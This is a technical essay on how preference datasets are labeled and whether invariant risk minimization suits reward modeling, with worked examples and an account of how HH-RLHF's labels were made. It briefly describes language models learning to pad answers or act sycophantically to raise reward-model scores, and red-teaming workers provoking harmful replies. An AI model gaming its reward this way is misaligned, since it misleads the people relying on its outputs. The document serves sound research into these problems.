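# Differences in how preference datasets are labeled, and the invariance assumption in reward modeling

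## Background: preference labels, reward models and invariance across datasets

A reward model is a machine learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that estimates how good the response is. Developers use reward models to train and rank language models. They build reward models from preference datasets, which are collections of prompts, each with two or more responses and a label that records which response the labeler preferred. To get the labels, some teams pay people to compare responses, others count votes on internet forums, and others have a second language model judge the responses.

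Many teams merge several such datasets. One family of training methods also tries to use the differences between them, by keeping only the features that predict the labels in the same way in every dataset. These methods assume that the features worth keeping predict the labels in the same way everywhere, which is far from obvious when one dataset's labels come from paid raters and another's from Reddit.

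### Prompt, responses, label

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, write the making of a preference dataset as a product of three probabilities:

$$\Pr(x, A, B, y) = \Pr(x)\cdot\Pr(A, B \mid x)\cdot\Pr(y \mid x, A, B)$$

Here x is the prompt, A and B are the two responses, and y is the label, which is 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins. The first factor is the prompt distribution, which depends on who writes the prompts and on what topics. The second is the response distribution, which depends on which models or people answer and how. The third is the label distribution, the probability that A wins given the prompt and both responses.

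The way responses are generated affects which preferences a dataset can reveal. If both responses in every pair are equally formal, the labels can't show whether annotators care about formality. In two of the datasets that Movva and colleagues analyzed, PRISM and Community Alignment, annotators received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 different language models, while Community Alignment's came from a single model asked for four answers with diverse values. The PRISM pairs ended up differing mostly in style, tone and whether the model answered at all, while the Community Alignment pairs differed mostly in what the answers recommended.

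The third factor depends on the procedure that produced y, even though y is only a 0 or a 1. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on training language models with human feedback, describes several collection interfaces. Early work on Anthropic's Claude used an 8-point scale with no middle option, which forced raters to pick a side, whereas the public site Chatbot Arena let visitors declare a tie. Almost everyone then collapses the answers into "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so two datasets can have identical columns but different labeling mechanisms. A labeling mechanism is the whole process that turns a pair into a label: the source of the judgments, the instructions it received, what it was shown, and how its answers were aggregated.

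### From labels to scores

To get from comparisons to scores, nearly all reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the probability of preferring A to B is the logistic function σ of the difference between their scores:

$$\Pr(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

If A scores 1 point more than B, the predicted probability that A wins is 0.73. A gap of 2 points gives 0.88, and equal scores give 0.5. Because the predictions depend only on the gap, adding 10 to every score for a given prompt doesn't change them, and a score of 7 means nothing on its own.

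Training adjusts r to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimizing −log σ(score of the chosen response − score of the rejected one). If r scores response A 1 point higher than response B, the loss is 0.31 when the label prefers A and 1.31 when it prefers B.

The fitted gap depends on both how much better A is and how reliably this group of labelers notices. If a careful group picks A 73% of the time, the fitted gap is 1. If a hastier group agrees that A is better but picks it only 60% of the time, the fitted gap for the same pair is about 0.4.

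In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model generates responses and the trained reward model scores them in place of the labelers. The language model is then trained to produce higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular simpler method, uses the same logistic loss but fits the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

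### Why people want invariance

Reward models learn whatever features predict the label, including some that have little to do with quality. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, list length, an agreeable tone and sycophancy as common examples. These are spurious features, meaning that they predict labels but aren't part of the quality one wants to reward. A mild preference for length might do little harm in a reward model that only ranks finished answers, but it is a bigger problem in RLHF, where the language model is trained to increase the score and will learn to do so by padding its answers.

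More data of the same kind does not stop a model from relying on spurious features. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, describe two ways DPO comes to depend on a spurious feature even with unlimited data. Either the feature differs on average between winners and losers, or it correlates with a feature that labelers do care about and is credited with part of that feature's effect. Both are properties of the distribution that the pairs come from, so a larger sample only makes the estimates of them more precise. A reward model that exploits surface cues can therefore be fitting its training data correctly. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a paper on debiasing reward models, points out that the cues such a model learns to exploit do predict the chosen response in that data.

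A second dataset can help show which correlations are stable. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), which introduced the method of that name (IRM), starts with the example of image classifiers that recognize cows by the landscape behind them. It proposes keeping the training data divided into environments, which are subsets with different distributions, and learning only the correlations that are stable across all of them. A cow's shape stays the same across environments while the background changes. Pooled training merges the environments and discards the record of where each example came from, which is the information needed to tell the two apart.

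A made-up example shows how this would apply to preferences. Suppose the labelers of two datasets care only about accuracy and pick the more accurate response 90% of the time. The more accurate response is also the longer one in 80% of pairs in the first dataset and 50% in the second. The longer response then wins 74% of comparisons in the first dataset (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), 50% in the second, and 62% if the two are merged in equal parts. Length is much easier to detect in a text than accuracy, so a reward model trained on the merged data will probably rely on length to some degree. A method that compares the datasets can drop length because the longer response's win rate changes from 74% to 50%, while the more accurate response's stays at 90%.

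The example works because the spurious correlations vary across environments while the relationships that matter for the task stay the same. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of IRM in text classification, states both conditions. If every dataset favors length equally, IRM has no basis for discarding it. The study meets the first condition because it constructs its own environments, with spurious correlations of different strengths. Someone who downloads existing preference datasets cannot control either condition.

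### Covariate shift and concept shift

Datasets can differ in two ways. The definitions used here match those that *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (Robey, Pappas and Hassani, 2021) gives for prediction problems in general.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of prompts and responses changes, but the label probability for any given pair stays the same. The two datasets in the accuracy example differ only in this way. They contain different mixes of pairs, but given the same pair, both groups of labelers would prefer response A with the same probability.

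Concept shift, also called posterior drift, is a change across datasets in the label probability for the same prompt and pair of responses. For example, the prompt might be "How do I get red wine out of a carpet?", with response A giving numbered instructions and response B giving the same tip in one casual line. Paid raters told to reward helpfulness might choose A 80% of the time, and forum voters 45%. Both groups see the same prompt and responses, so differences in the text can't explain the gap.

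Covariate shift is a change in the first or second of the three factors, and concept shift is a change in the third.

Robey and colleagues note that concept shift is also called spurious correlation, which causes confusion because invariance methods are supposed to remove spurious correlations. Whether the label probability changes depends on how much of the pair is observed. In the accuracy example, the win rate moves from 74% to 50% if only the lengths are observed, which is concept shift with respect to length, but it stays the same once accuracy is observed. IRM needs shifts like the one in length to work. In the carpet example, the two groups disagree about the full text, so no richer description of the text will bring 80% and 45% together.

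The invariance assumption is that, given the right features of a pair, the probability of each label is the same in every environment.

### Three datasets and one question

Three widely used preference datasets get their labels from very different sources. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, paid raters compared an AI assistant's replies. Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) consists of questions and answers from Reddit, and its preference labels are based on users' votes on the answers. In UltraFeedback, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored the responses, and each training pair consists of a high-scoring response and a low-scoring one.

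The first two factors differ among the three datasets, since a Reddit thread and a chatbot transcript contain different questions and answers. The third factor, the probability that A beats B, may or may not stay constant when the labeler changes.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trains reward models on one preference dataset and tests them on another. It treats each dataset as its own distribution, with its own prompts, response styles, annotation protocol and artifacts. All of these can change at once between datasets, so this kind of test alone can't show which of them caused a drop in accuracy.

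Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users favor informality and jokes, while the annotators of HH-RLHF and PRISM disfavor them, which gives some reason to doubt that preferences are invariant across datasets. These correlations were measured on different pairs in each dataset, so they don't show that the two groups would disagree about the same pair. But a difference in direction is harder to explain away than a difference in strength, so it is a serious concern for anyone planning to treat these datasets as environments.

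### How much work applies IRM to preference datasets

Apparently, no paper has applied IRM itself with preference datasets as the environments. Searches in late 2026 for papers that name IRM, or its close relative V-REx, alongside reward models or preference data found no example. The searches were not exhaustive, so one may exist, but this is not an established practice. Related methods exist, but each differs from this setup in an important way.

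Several methods make a reward model insensitive to particular features without comparing datasets. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) sort responses into bins by length and penalize the reward model when its scores are distributed differently from bin to bin. Ye and colleagues penalize correlations between the reward and a list of known shortcuts. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the model's internal representation in two and uses adversarial training to remove anything that predicts reward from one part. Ye and colleagues say they avoided IRM because it needs annotations of the spurious attributes, which preference data usually lack. This is only partly right, because the original method instead needs to know which environment each example belongs to. When the environments are datasets, that is already known,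 which is a large part of the idea's appeal.

Other methods compare environments but apply the penalty to the language model rather than the reward model. *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (Zheng, Shen et al., 2023) uses an algorithm to divide the training data into two groups whose average rewards differ as much as possible, then trains the language model to close the gap. Its reward model is an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) infers environments by clustering and adds an invariance penalty to DPO, but for product recommendation rather than chatbots.

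The most closely related recent method is probably the one in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026). Its environments are different phrasings of the same request, some with automatically checkable answers and some open-ended. Wang, Yao and colleagues began with V-REx, which penalizes the variance of the loss across environments, but found that the optimizer can reduce the variance as easily by getting worse at the reliable environment as by getting better at the unreliable one. They fixed this by using the reliable environment's performance as a target that the penalty cannot lower. Preference datasets would likely have the same problem. Labelers who agree with each other 60% of the time leave a higher minimum loss than labelers who agree 90% of the time, so a penalty on unequal losses would push the model to fit the cleaner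 dataset less well.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) trains a reward model on labeled data from one domain while making its internal representations of that domain and a second, unlabeled domain hard to tell apart. In one experiment, which translated SHP into Korean, Thai and Chinese, the method raised average accuracy on the translations from 0.621 to 0.661. But the translated pairs keep the labels that the English originals got from Reddit, so the label source doesn't change. The paper's theory also measures error in both domains against a single true reward function. The paper therefore addresses covariate shift but assumes there is no concept shift.

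The closest match in structure comes from robotics-style reinforcement learning. In *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) infer a reward function from experts' demonstrations and treat different experts as different environments, much as one might treat different label sources. They allow experts to have somewhat different preferences around a shared task, but explicitly assume that the probability of a given step counting as optimal is stable across all experts performing it.

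## Stating which probability must stay constant

Under the invariance assumption, the label probability is constant given "the right features of a pair". The assumption has three versions, depending on which features count as the right ones, and a set of datasets can satisfy one version but not the others.

### Three readings of the assumption

Let e be the dataset a comparison comes from, φ a function that turns a pair into features, and Q the true difference in quality between A and B, which nobody observes.

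| Reading | What must be the same for every e |
|---|---|
| Pair-level | $\Pr(y \mid x, A, B, e)$ |
| Feature-level | $\Pr(y \mid \varphi(x, A, B), e)$, for some φ |
| Quality-level | $\Pr(y \mid Q, e)$ |

Pair-level invariance is the absence of concept shift. When two datasets share no pairs, this invariance is a claim about labels nobody collected, such as how Reddit users would have voted on a chatbot's two replies.

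Pair-level invariance trivially implies feature-level invariance for some φ, because φ can return the whole pair. But it doesn't guarantee invariance for every φ. In the earlier accuracy example, both groups of labelers agreed on every pair, yet the longer response's win rate fell from 74% to 50%.

The converse doesn't hold, because disagreements about individual pairs can cancel out once φ discards some information. *Learning When the Concept Shifts* (Dharmakeerthi, Hur and Liang, 2026) describes a case where this is useful. In its model, a hidden factor influences both the inputs and the outcome, and its distribution differs between environments. The best predictor from the full input therefore differs between environments as well, but the best predictor from a projection of the input that the hidden factor doesn't affect is the same in all of them.

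A useless φ that returns the same value for every pair is also invariant if the order of A and B is random, because A then wins half the comparisons in every dataset. Some invariant φ therefore always exists, so the feature-level reading is informative only if φ must also predict the labels reasonably well.

Quality-level invariance neither implies pair-level invariance nor follows from it. Suppose response A is either better or worse than response B, and either longer or shorter. All labelers pick A with probability 0.5, plus 0.3 if it is better or minus 0.3 if it is worse, and plus 0.1 if it is longer or minus 0.1 if it is shorter. Pair-level invariance holds, but quality-level invariance can fail. If the better response is always the longer one in one dataset, it wins 90% of the time there, and if length is unrelated to quality in another dataset, it wins 80% of the time there. Now suppose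 length is unrelated to quality in both datasets, but the labelers of one add 0.1 for greater length while the labelers of the other subtract 0.1. The better response wins 80% of the time in both, so quality-level invariance holds, yet the two groups have different label probabilities for every pair. The two kinds of invariance are equivalent only if labelers respond to nothing except quality.

If the text of a pair determines its quality gap, quality-level invariance implies feature-level invariance, because we can set φ equal to Q. But if quality depends on something outside the text, such as whether a suggested fix works on the user's machine, no function of the text equals Q.

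Many people who talk about invariance across preference datasets probably have the quality-level reading in mind, which preference labels can't check. Suppose two datasets contain different pairs, and the better response wins 73% of comparisons in the first and 60% in the second. The quality gaps could be equal and the second group of labelers hastier, as in the earlier example, or the labelers could be equally careful and the gaps smaller in the second dataset. Both explanations predict the same labels, so collecting more labels won't show which is correct.

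Separating the two accounts requires pairs whose quality gap is known without asking the labelers, such as answers to math problems that can be checked, or responses into which a researcher has inserted errors. Wang, Yao and colleagues had such pairs for their prompts with automatically checkable answers. These pairs test only the kind of quality they measure, so agreement on arithmetic is weak evidence of agreement on tact.

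### The IRM objective and its condition

IRM searches for a φ that satisfies the feature-level reading. It splits a predictor into φ, which turns a pair into features, and w, which turns the features into a prediction. Writing $R^e$ for the average loss in environment e, the problem is:

$$\min_{\varphi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\varphi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\varphi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

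The constraint requires a single w to be the best possible one in every environment. Among the combinations that meet it, IRM picks the one with the lowest total loss.

Reward models train on log loss (the logistic loss described earlier). Under log loss, the best w for a given φ predicts the exact probability of the label given those features. The constraint then reduces, as Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, writes, to a statement of conditional independence:

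$$y \perp e \mid \varphi(x,A,B)$$

Once the features are known, learning which dataset a pair came from must not change the prediction. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, give an equivalent condition in terms of the label's expected value, which for a 0-or-1 label is its probability. They add that the condition only has to hold for feature values that occur in both environments. This restriction matters a great deal for datasets that look nothing alike.

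The condition is weaker under 0-1 loss, which only counts wrong picks, because the best w then depends only on which response is more likely to win. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) observes that IRM in this case requires the environments to agree only on where the probability crosses one half. If a response wins 55% of the time in one dataset and 95% in another, that difference violates the condition under log loss but not under 0-1 loss.

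### What may change between environments

The 2019 IRM paper illustrates the condition with three variables in a chain. X₁ is random, Y is X₁ plus noise, and X₂ is Y plus more noise. X₁ and the noise in Y have the same standard deviation, which varies by environment. A least-squares regression that predicts Y from its cause, X₁, has a coefficient of 1 in every environment. If X₂ is added as a predictor, the coefficients change with the environment. They are 0.5 for X₁ and 0.5 for X₂ when the standard deviation is 1, and 0.2 and 0.8 when it is 2.

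The noise in Y changes between environments here, but the example still works because least squares estimates only the average of Y given X₁, and noise centered on zero doesn't change that average. A preference label, however, is either 0 or 1, so its average is the probability that it is 1. Noise from less careful labelers pulls that probability toward one half, which breaks the condition. For example, replacing 20% of the labels in a dataset with coin flips would lower a response's win rate from 90% to 82%.

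IRM builds on an older method called invariant causal prediction, which states more explicitly what has to stay fixed. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, assume that the inputs can have any distribution in each environment, while the outcome Y always follows the same equation with the same noise distribution. They prove that the direct causes of Y satisfy this assumption if the environments arise from interventions on any variables other than Y. Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, call the same restriction the modularity condition, under which the probability of Y given its causes stays constant across environments where nobody has intervened on Y.

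In a preference dataset, Y is the label. Replacing paid raters with Reddit voters, or Reddit voters with GPT-4, changes how the label is produced, which is an intervention on Y of the kind that Peters and colleagues exclude. They would allow changes in topic, in the models that wrote the responses, or in typical response length.

The causal argument gives no reason to expect two labeling mechanisms to produce nearly the same probabilities, though they could. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, use the annotator's identity as a standard example of an environment in which the label probability changes, because different people read the same sentence differently. The probability might change even when the annotators stay the same. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the possibility that a single rater's labels shift with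 the conditions of the work.

Peters and colleagues suggest a way to relax the invariance assumption when interventions on Y are rare, which is to look for a set of variables that is invariant in all but a few environments, without knowing which few. That could help someone who has twenty datasets from one annotation company and two from elsewhere. It doesn't help with HH-RLHF, SHP and UltraFeedback, because each dataset has its own kind of labeler and there is no unaffected majority.

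The word "spurious" also has a different meaning in the causal literature than in work on reward models. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, call a factor spurious if it is associated with Y but does not cause it, and they argue that invariance to a factor makes sense only if the factor does not cause Y. In their example, the lighting in a photograph of a patient's retina may correlate with the disease but does not cause it. If raters pick longer answers because they are longer, however, length is a cause of the label, and a method that correctly finds the label's stable causes will keep it.

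### A worked example with length and quality

The following example shows how badly this can go. Let q be +1 if A is the better response and −1 if B is. Let l be +1 if A is longer and −1 if B is. The two are independent, and each value is equally likely. In each of three label sources:

$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred}) = 0.5 + a\,q + 0.1\,l$$

The weight on quality, a, is 0.30 in the first source, 0.15 in the second and 0.35 in the third. The weight on length is the same in all three.

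| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better and longer | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| A better but shorter | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| A worse but longer | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| A worse and shorter | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| A better, averaged over length | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| A longer, averaged over quality | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Any φ computed from q and l amounts to a way of grouping the first four rows, because it gives any two kinds of pair either the same value or different values. There are only 15 ways to group four rows, so we can check them all.

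The average probability in a group is 0.5, plus a times the group's average q, plus 0.1 times its average l. Since a differs between sources, this average is constant across sources only if the group's average q is zero, which means the group has as many rows where A is better as rows where A is worse. This rules out the 11 groupings that contain a group of one or three rows, including the full pair, which keeps all four rows separate.

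Four groupings remain:

- Grouping by quality gives 0.80, 0.65 and 0.85 for the better response, so it fails.
- Putting all four rows together passes, and predicts 0.5 for everything.
- Grouping by whether the better response is also the longer one passes too, and also predicts 0.5 for everything.
- Grouping by length passes, and predicts 0.6 for the longer response.

Length has the lowest loss of the passing options, so IRM selects it. Its log loss is 0.673 in every source, compared with 0.693 for a constant guess of 0.5. Exact IRM therefore returns a reward model that scores responses by length and ignores quality.

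Quality predicts the preferred response better than length does in all three sources, with accuracies of 80%, 65% and 85%, against 60% for length. A predictor that uses only quality and is fitted to each source separately has log losses of 0.50, 0.65 and 0.42. A model trained in the ordinary way on both features, with the sources pooled, has an average log loss of 0.51 and picks the better response in all four kinds of pair.

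A predictor that uses only quality has to give the better response the same probability in all three sources, and the pooled average is 0.77. That is overconfident for the second source, where the predictor has a log loss of 0.68, slightly worse than length. This partly supports IRM, because someone who needed calibrated probabilities for an unknown fourth source might have a reason to distrust quality. That reason doesn't apply to someone who wants a reward model to tell good responses from bad ones.

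Invariant causal prediction (Peters et al.) is more conservative than IRM here. It tests every set of variables and reports only the variables that appear in all the sets that pass. The set containing only length passes, but so does the empty set, because A wins half the time in every source. These two sets share no variables, so the procedure would report none, a result that isn't useful but wouldn't be mistaken for a reward model.

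Quality fails the log-loss condition, but which response is better doesn't change between sources. In each column of the table, the four kinds of pair come in the same order, and A's probability is above one half exactly when A is the better response. Under 0-1 loss, the rule "pick the better response" is therefore optimal in all three sources, so quality passes. Length passes too, but predictions based on quality have fewer errors, so IRM with 0-1 loss would select quality.

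Lopez-Paz's motivation for invariance also seems to fit the weaker condition better. He argues that to believe a city is the capital of France, we should want to hear it from the radio, friends, newspapers and teachers, not just very often from one of them. This requires the sources to agree on the answer, but not to be right equally often. Under log loss, IRM requires the equivalent of both.

### Changes of scale, of weights and of sign

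Some ways label sources can break the condition matter much more than others. Suppose each source follows a Bradley-Terry model in which the score gap between A and B is a weighted sum of their differences, such as how much more accurate or longer A is.

A change of scale multiplies all the weights by the same number. If A scores 1 point higher than B in one source, A has a 0.73 chance of winning. In a source whose weights are three times as large, A's chance is 0.95. Both sources would rank any set of responses in the same order, and a reward model fitted to either would pick the same winners. Averaging several votes into one label or using more careful labelers can cause this change.

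In a change of feature weights, the sources use the same features but weight them differently. Suppose one source gives accuracy a weight of 2 and friendliness a weight of 1, and another reverses these weights. If A is one unit ahead on both features, A has a 0.95 chance of being preferred in both sources. If A is one unit more accurate and B is one unit friendlier, A's chance is 0.73 in the first source and 0.27 in the second. The two sources can favor different responses only when a pair forces a trade-off between the features.

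The sign of a feature's effect reverses when one source rewards the feature and another penalizes it, as seems to happen with informality on Reddit and in HH-RLHF. The sources then disagree even about two responses that differ only in that feature. If the two effects are equally strong, they cancel out in the pooled data, and a model trained on it learns that the feature doesn't matter, which is wrong for both sources.

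Under log loss, the exact condition fails whenever the probability changes between sources, whether from 0.73 to 0.95 or from 0.73 to 0.27. The first change is harmless if one only needs to know which response wins, since both probabilities favor the same response. Zhu and colleagues prove that ignoring the source does not reduce accuracy if the best decision is the same in every source. Some methods are designed to tolerate changes of scale.

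Real differences between sources will usually mix a change in scale with a change in relative weights. In the length-and-quality example, converting the probabilities to log-odds gives quality and length weights of 1.52 and 0.67 in the first source, 0.65 and 0.45 in the second, and 2.02 and 0.92 in the third. The quality weight is 2.3 times the length weight in the first source and 2.2 times in the third, so these two differ almost entirely in scale. In the second source the ratio is only 1.4, so it differs from the others in relative weights as well as scale.

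### The soft penalty when nothing useful is invariant

Nobody solves the exact IRM problem for a neural network, because it nests one optimization inside another. The 2019 paper proposed an approximation called IRMv1, which replaces the constraint with a penalty. In Kamath and colleagues' notation, adapted to a score gap f, it is:

$$\min_{f}\ \sum_e \Big[\, R^e(f) + \lambda \Big(\tfrac{d}{dw} R^e(w f)\Big|_{w=1}\Big)^2 \Big]$$

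The term in parentheses measures whether multiplying all the scores by a number slightly above or below 1 would lower the loss in that environment. The term is zero if the scores already have the best scale for that environment. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* describes λ as controlling the tradeoff between ordinary fit and invariance. Setting λ = 0 gives pooled training.

Suppose the three sources differ only in scale, so that no useful feature satisfies the condition. The first source keeps its log-odds weights, rounded to 1.5 for quality and 0.7 for length, while the second source's weights are half as large and the third's are one and a half times as large. The better response now wins 80%, 67% and 87% of comparisons, and the longer one wins 61%, 58% and 60%. Both features fail the exact condition, as does every other grouping that predicts anything. Exact IRM would therefore give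 every response the same score, even though the three sources agree on which response should win every pair. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, lists this kind of collapse to invariant but uninformative features among the ways IRM fails.

With a finite λ, the result is a compromise. Minimizing the penalized loss for these three sources, with equal amounts of data from each, gives:

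| λ | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Score gap when A is better but shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pooled) | 1.35 | 0.57 | +0.78 |
| 20 | 0.43 | 0.79 | −0.36 |
| Approaching infinity | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At λ = 20, the model's weight on quality has fallen by two thirds, and it relies on length more than the pooled model does. When quality and length conflict, it scores the longer, worse response higher, which none of the three sources would do.

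This happens for two reasons. First, the penalty grows with how much a feature's predictive strength varies between sources, and a weak feature has little strength to vary. A weight of 1 on quality adds about 40 times as much as a weight of 1 on length to the part of the penalty that comes from differences between sources. Second, cutting the weight on quality makes the scores too small overall, so scaling them up would lower the loss. This also adds to the penalty, and putting more weight on length corrects it while adding the least to the rest of the penalty.

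Kamath and colleagues found a similar effect in a setting that should have suited IRM much better, because one feature was invariant. In their setup, two bits predict the label. The first disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment, while the second disagrees 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. Exact IRM correctly uses only the first bit. The linear version of IRM, which IRMv1 approximates, relies on the second bit more than pooled training does. In a test environment where the second bit disagrees with the label 90% of the time, the squared loss was 0.18 for exact IRM, 0.28 for pooled training and 0.38 for linear IRM. Even infinitely many training environments do not always fix the problem.

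Having too few environments is a separate obstacle. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyzes a model with some features whose relationship to the label is fixed and others whose relationship varies. In the linear case, IRM recovers the right predictor only if there are more environments than varying feature dimensions. Otherwise, its solution relies on the varying features. Three preference datasets, treated as environments, would be enough for only two varying dimensions, but length, formatting, tone and willingness to answer already make four.

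The experimental results are not encouraging either. Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, writes that there was limited evidence that IRM was better than pooled training. Zhu and colleagues quote a well-known benchmark study, also co-written by Lopez-Paz, in which no method beat carefully tuned pooled training by more than 1%. They argue that this is because a single classifier works well across all the environments in most such benchmarks, most of which consist of images. If so, the weak results come from the easier case and are little evidence of what happens when the labelers change.

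A further problem may matter more than the others for large reward models. The invariance condition only applies to feature values that occur in more than one environment, and a chatbot transcript and a Reddit answer are easy to tell apart from the text alone. If φ retains enough of the text to identify the dataset, φ determines e, so the independence condition holds whatever the labelers did. The soft penalty is also zero for a model that recognizes each dataset by its style and fits that dataset's own label probabilities, because such a model has the best possible scale in each dataset.

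Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a related result for nonlinear models. They construct a predictor that nearly optimizes the penalized objective and almost matches the invariant predictor on the training environments, but behaves like one trained on pooled data when the test environment is different enough. If the varying features reverse direction there, its accuracy is close to zero. A low IRM penalty across HH-RLHF and SHP could therefore mean that the label probabilities are invariant, or only that the model can distinguish Reddit comments from chatbot responses.

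## Documenting how the labels were made in HH-RLHF, SHP and UltraFeedback

When working with several preference datasets, a good first step, before trying an IRM penalty, is to check how each team collected its labels. These records can't prove that the invariance assumption holds, but they can give strong reasons to doubt it. If one group of annotators picked the more helpful reply and another picked the more harmful one, we can expect their labels to differ without running a statistical test.

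### HH-RLHF: paid workers steering their own chats

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic built HH-RLHF. A worker typed a message to a language model, saw two replies, picked one, and continued the chat from there. Each pick became one comparison, and a typical conversation produced about four.

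So the person who wrote the request also judged the replies. Suppose a worker asks for a toast for her brother's wedding and picks the sillier of two drafts. She may know that he hates solemn speeches, a fact missing from the transcript. A rater who saw only the transcript could reasonably pick the other draft, and no function of the text would explain why their choices differ.

Workers did one of two tasks. In the helpfulness task, they asked for help with any text-based job and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke bad behavior, such as advice on robbing a bank, and chose the more harmful reply. Because the chat continued from the chosen reply, conversations tended to improve in the helpfulness task and get worse in the red-teaming task. Bai and colleagues think this made it harder to train a model that is both helpful and harmless, and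 they advise others to continue the chat from the better reply.

The reversed question is easy to miss in the finished data. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, describes the workers' label as marking the more helpful or more harmless response. Since red-teamers clicked the more harmful one, someone presumably flipped those labels before training. Each line in Anthropic's public release holds one "chosen" text and one "rejected" text. A few dozen pairs from the harmlessness files are worth reading before use to confirm that "chosen" means the less harmful reply, because a mistake here would reverse every label.

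HH-RLHF therefore contains two labeling mechanisms. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly for one task does much worse than chance on the other. A model that has learned to reward useful answers will presumably also reward useful instructions for robbing a bank. Both the prompts and the question annotators answered differ between the tasks, so this result can't show how much each contributes. Models trained on a mixture did well on both tasks, probably because a request for help with a robbery looks so unlike other requests that the model can learn from the prompt which standard to apply. The same ability makes a low IRM penalty hard to interpret.

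When Anthropic first reviewed its workers, the 20 or so most prolific had produced about 80% of the data. Anthropic later sent its priority tasks to about 30 "select" workers, roughly half from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and half from the freelancing site Upwork. A second, less regular group did mostly red teaming, so the two halves of the dataset differ in who judged as well as in what the judges had to pick. Anthropic chose the select workers for the quality and variety of their writing, guessing that people who wrote interesting messages would also be good judges. It did not filter workers by how often their labels agreed with anyone else's, and the mix of workers changed during the project.

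Anthropic mostly let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, but it did give them some written guidance. A pop-up gave basic instructions, a linked page gave worked examples for the helpfulness task, and researchers discussed hard cases with the select workers on Slack. In the longer instructions, Anthropic told workers to favor polite and friendly replies, to distrust web links and statistics, and never to reward a falsehood. Workers still often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, so the labels didn't always follow the instructions.

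Workers could say how strongly they preferred a reply. Anthropic dropped every comparison with the weakest available preference and gave the rest equal weight, so a mild preference and an overwhelming one look the same in the data. This filtering also makes the remaining labels more decisive than the full set would have been.

In the last phase, Upwork workers could edit one of the model's replies. Anthropic then recorded the edited version as preferred to the original, without having a worker compare the two. Bai and colleagues put this at under 10% of that phase's data, or at most about 2,200 pairs.

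The data came in three batches, each with its own source of replies:

| Batch | Where the replies came from | Helpfulness pairs | Red-teaming pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A 52-billion-parameter model with only light alignment training | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | Usually the best of 16 replies, as scored by a reward model trained on the base batch | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | A series of RLHF models, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

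The replies change between batches while the workers' task stays the same, as in covariate shift, but the label source also influenced the response distribution, because labels from the base batch trained the reward model that picked the replies in the next one. The workers' standards may also have changed as they got used to better models. Bai and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why some of their win rates differ from those in an earlier study.

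Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers' labels only about 63% of the time on roughly 320 test-set pairs. Bai and colleagues call this agreement poor compared with similar projects. They suspect the sample was unusually hard, because their reward model was several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

Suppose researchers and workers each pick the better reply with probability p and make mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so 63% agreement means p² + (1 − p)² = 0.63, which gives p ≈ 0.75. If the researchers were always right, the workers would be right 63% of the time. Neither calculation shows whether the workers were careless or the replies were nearly equal in quality.

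There is some evidence for the second explanation. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) converted responses into numerical vectors and measured how similar the two in each pair were. HH-RLHF had many more pairs of similar responses than UltraFeedback, as expected, since closely related models wrote most of the replies in HH-RLHF.

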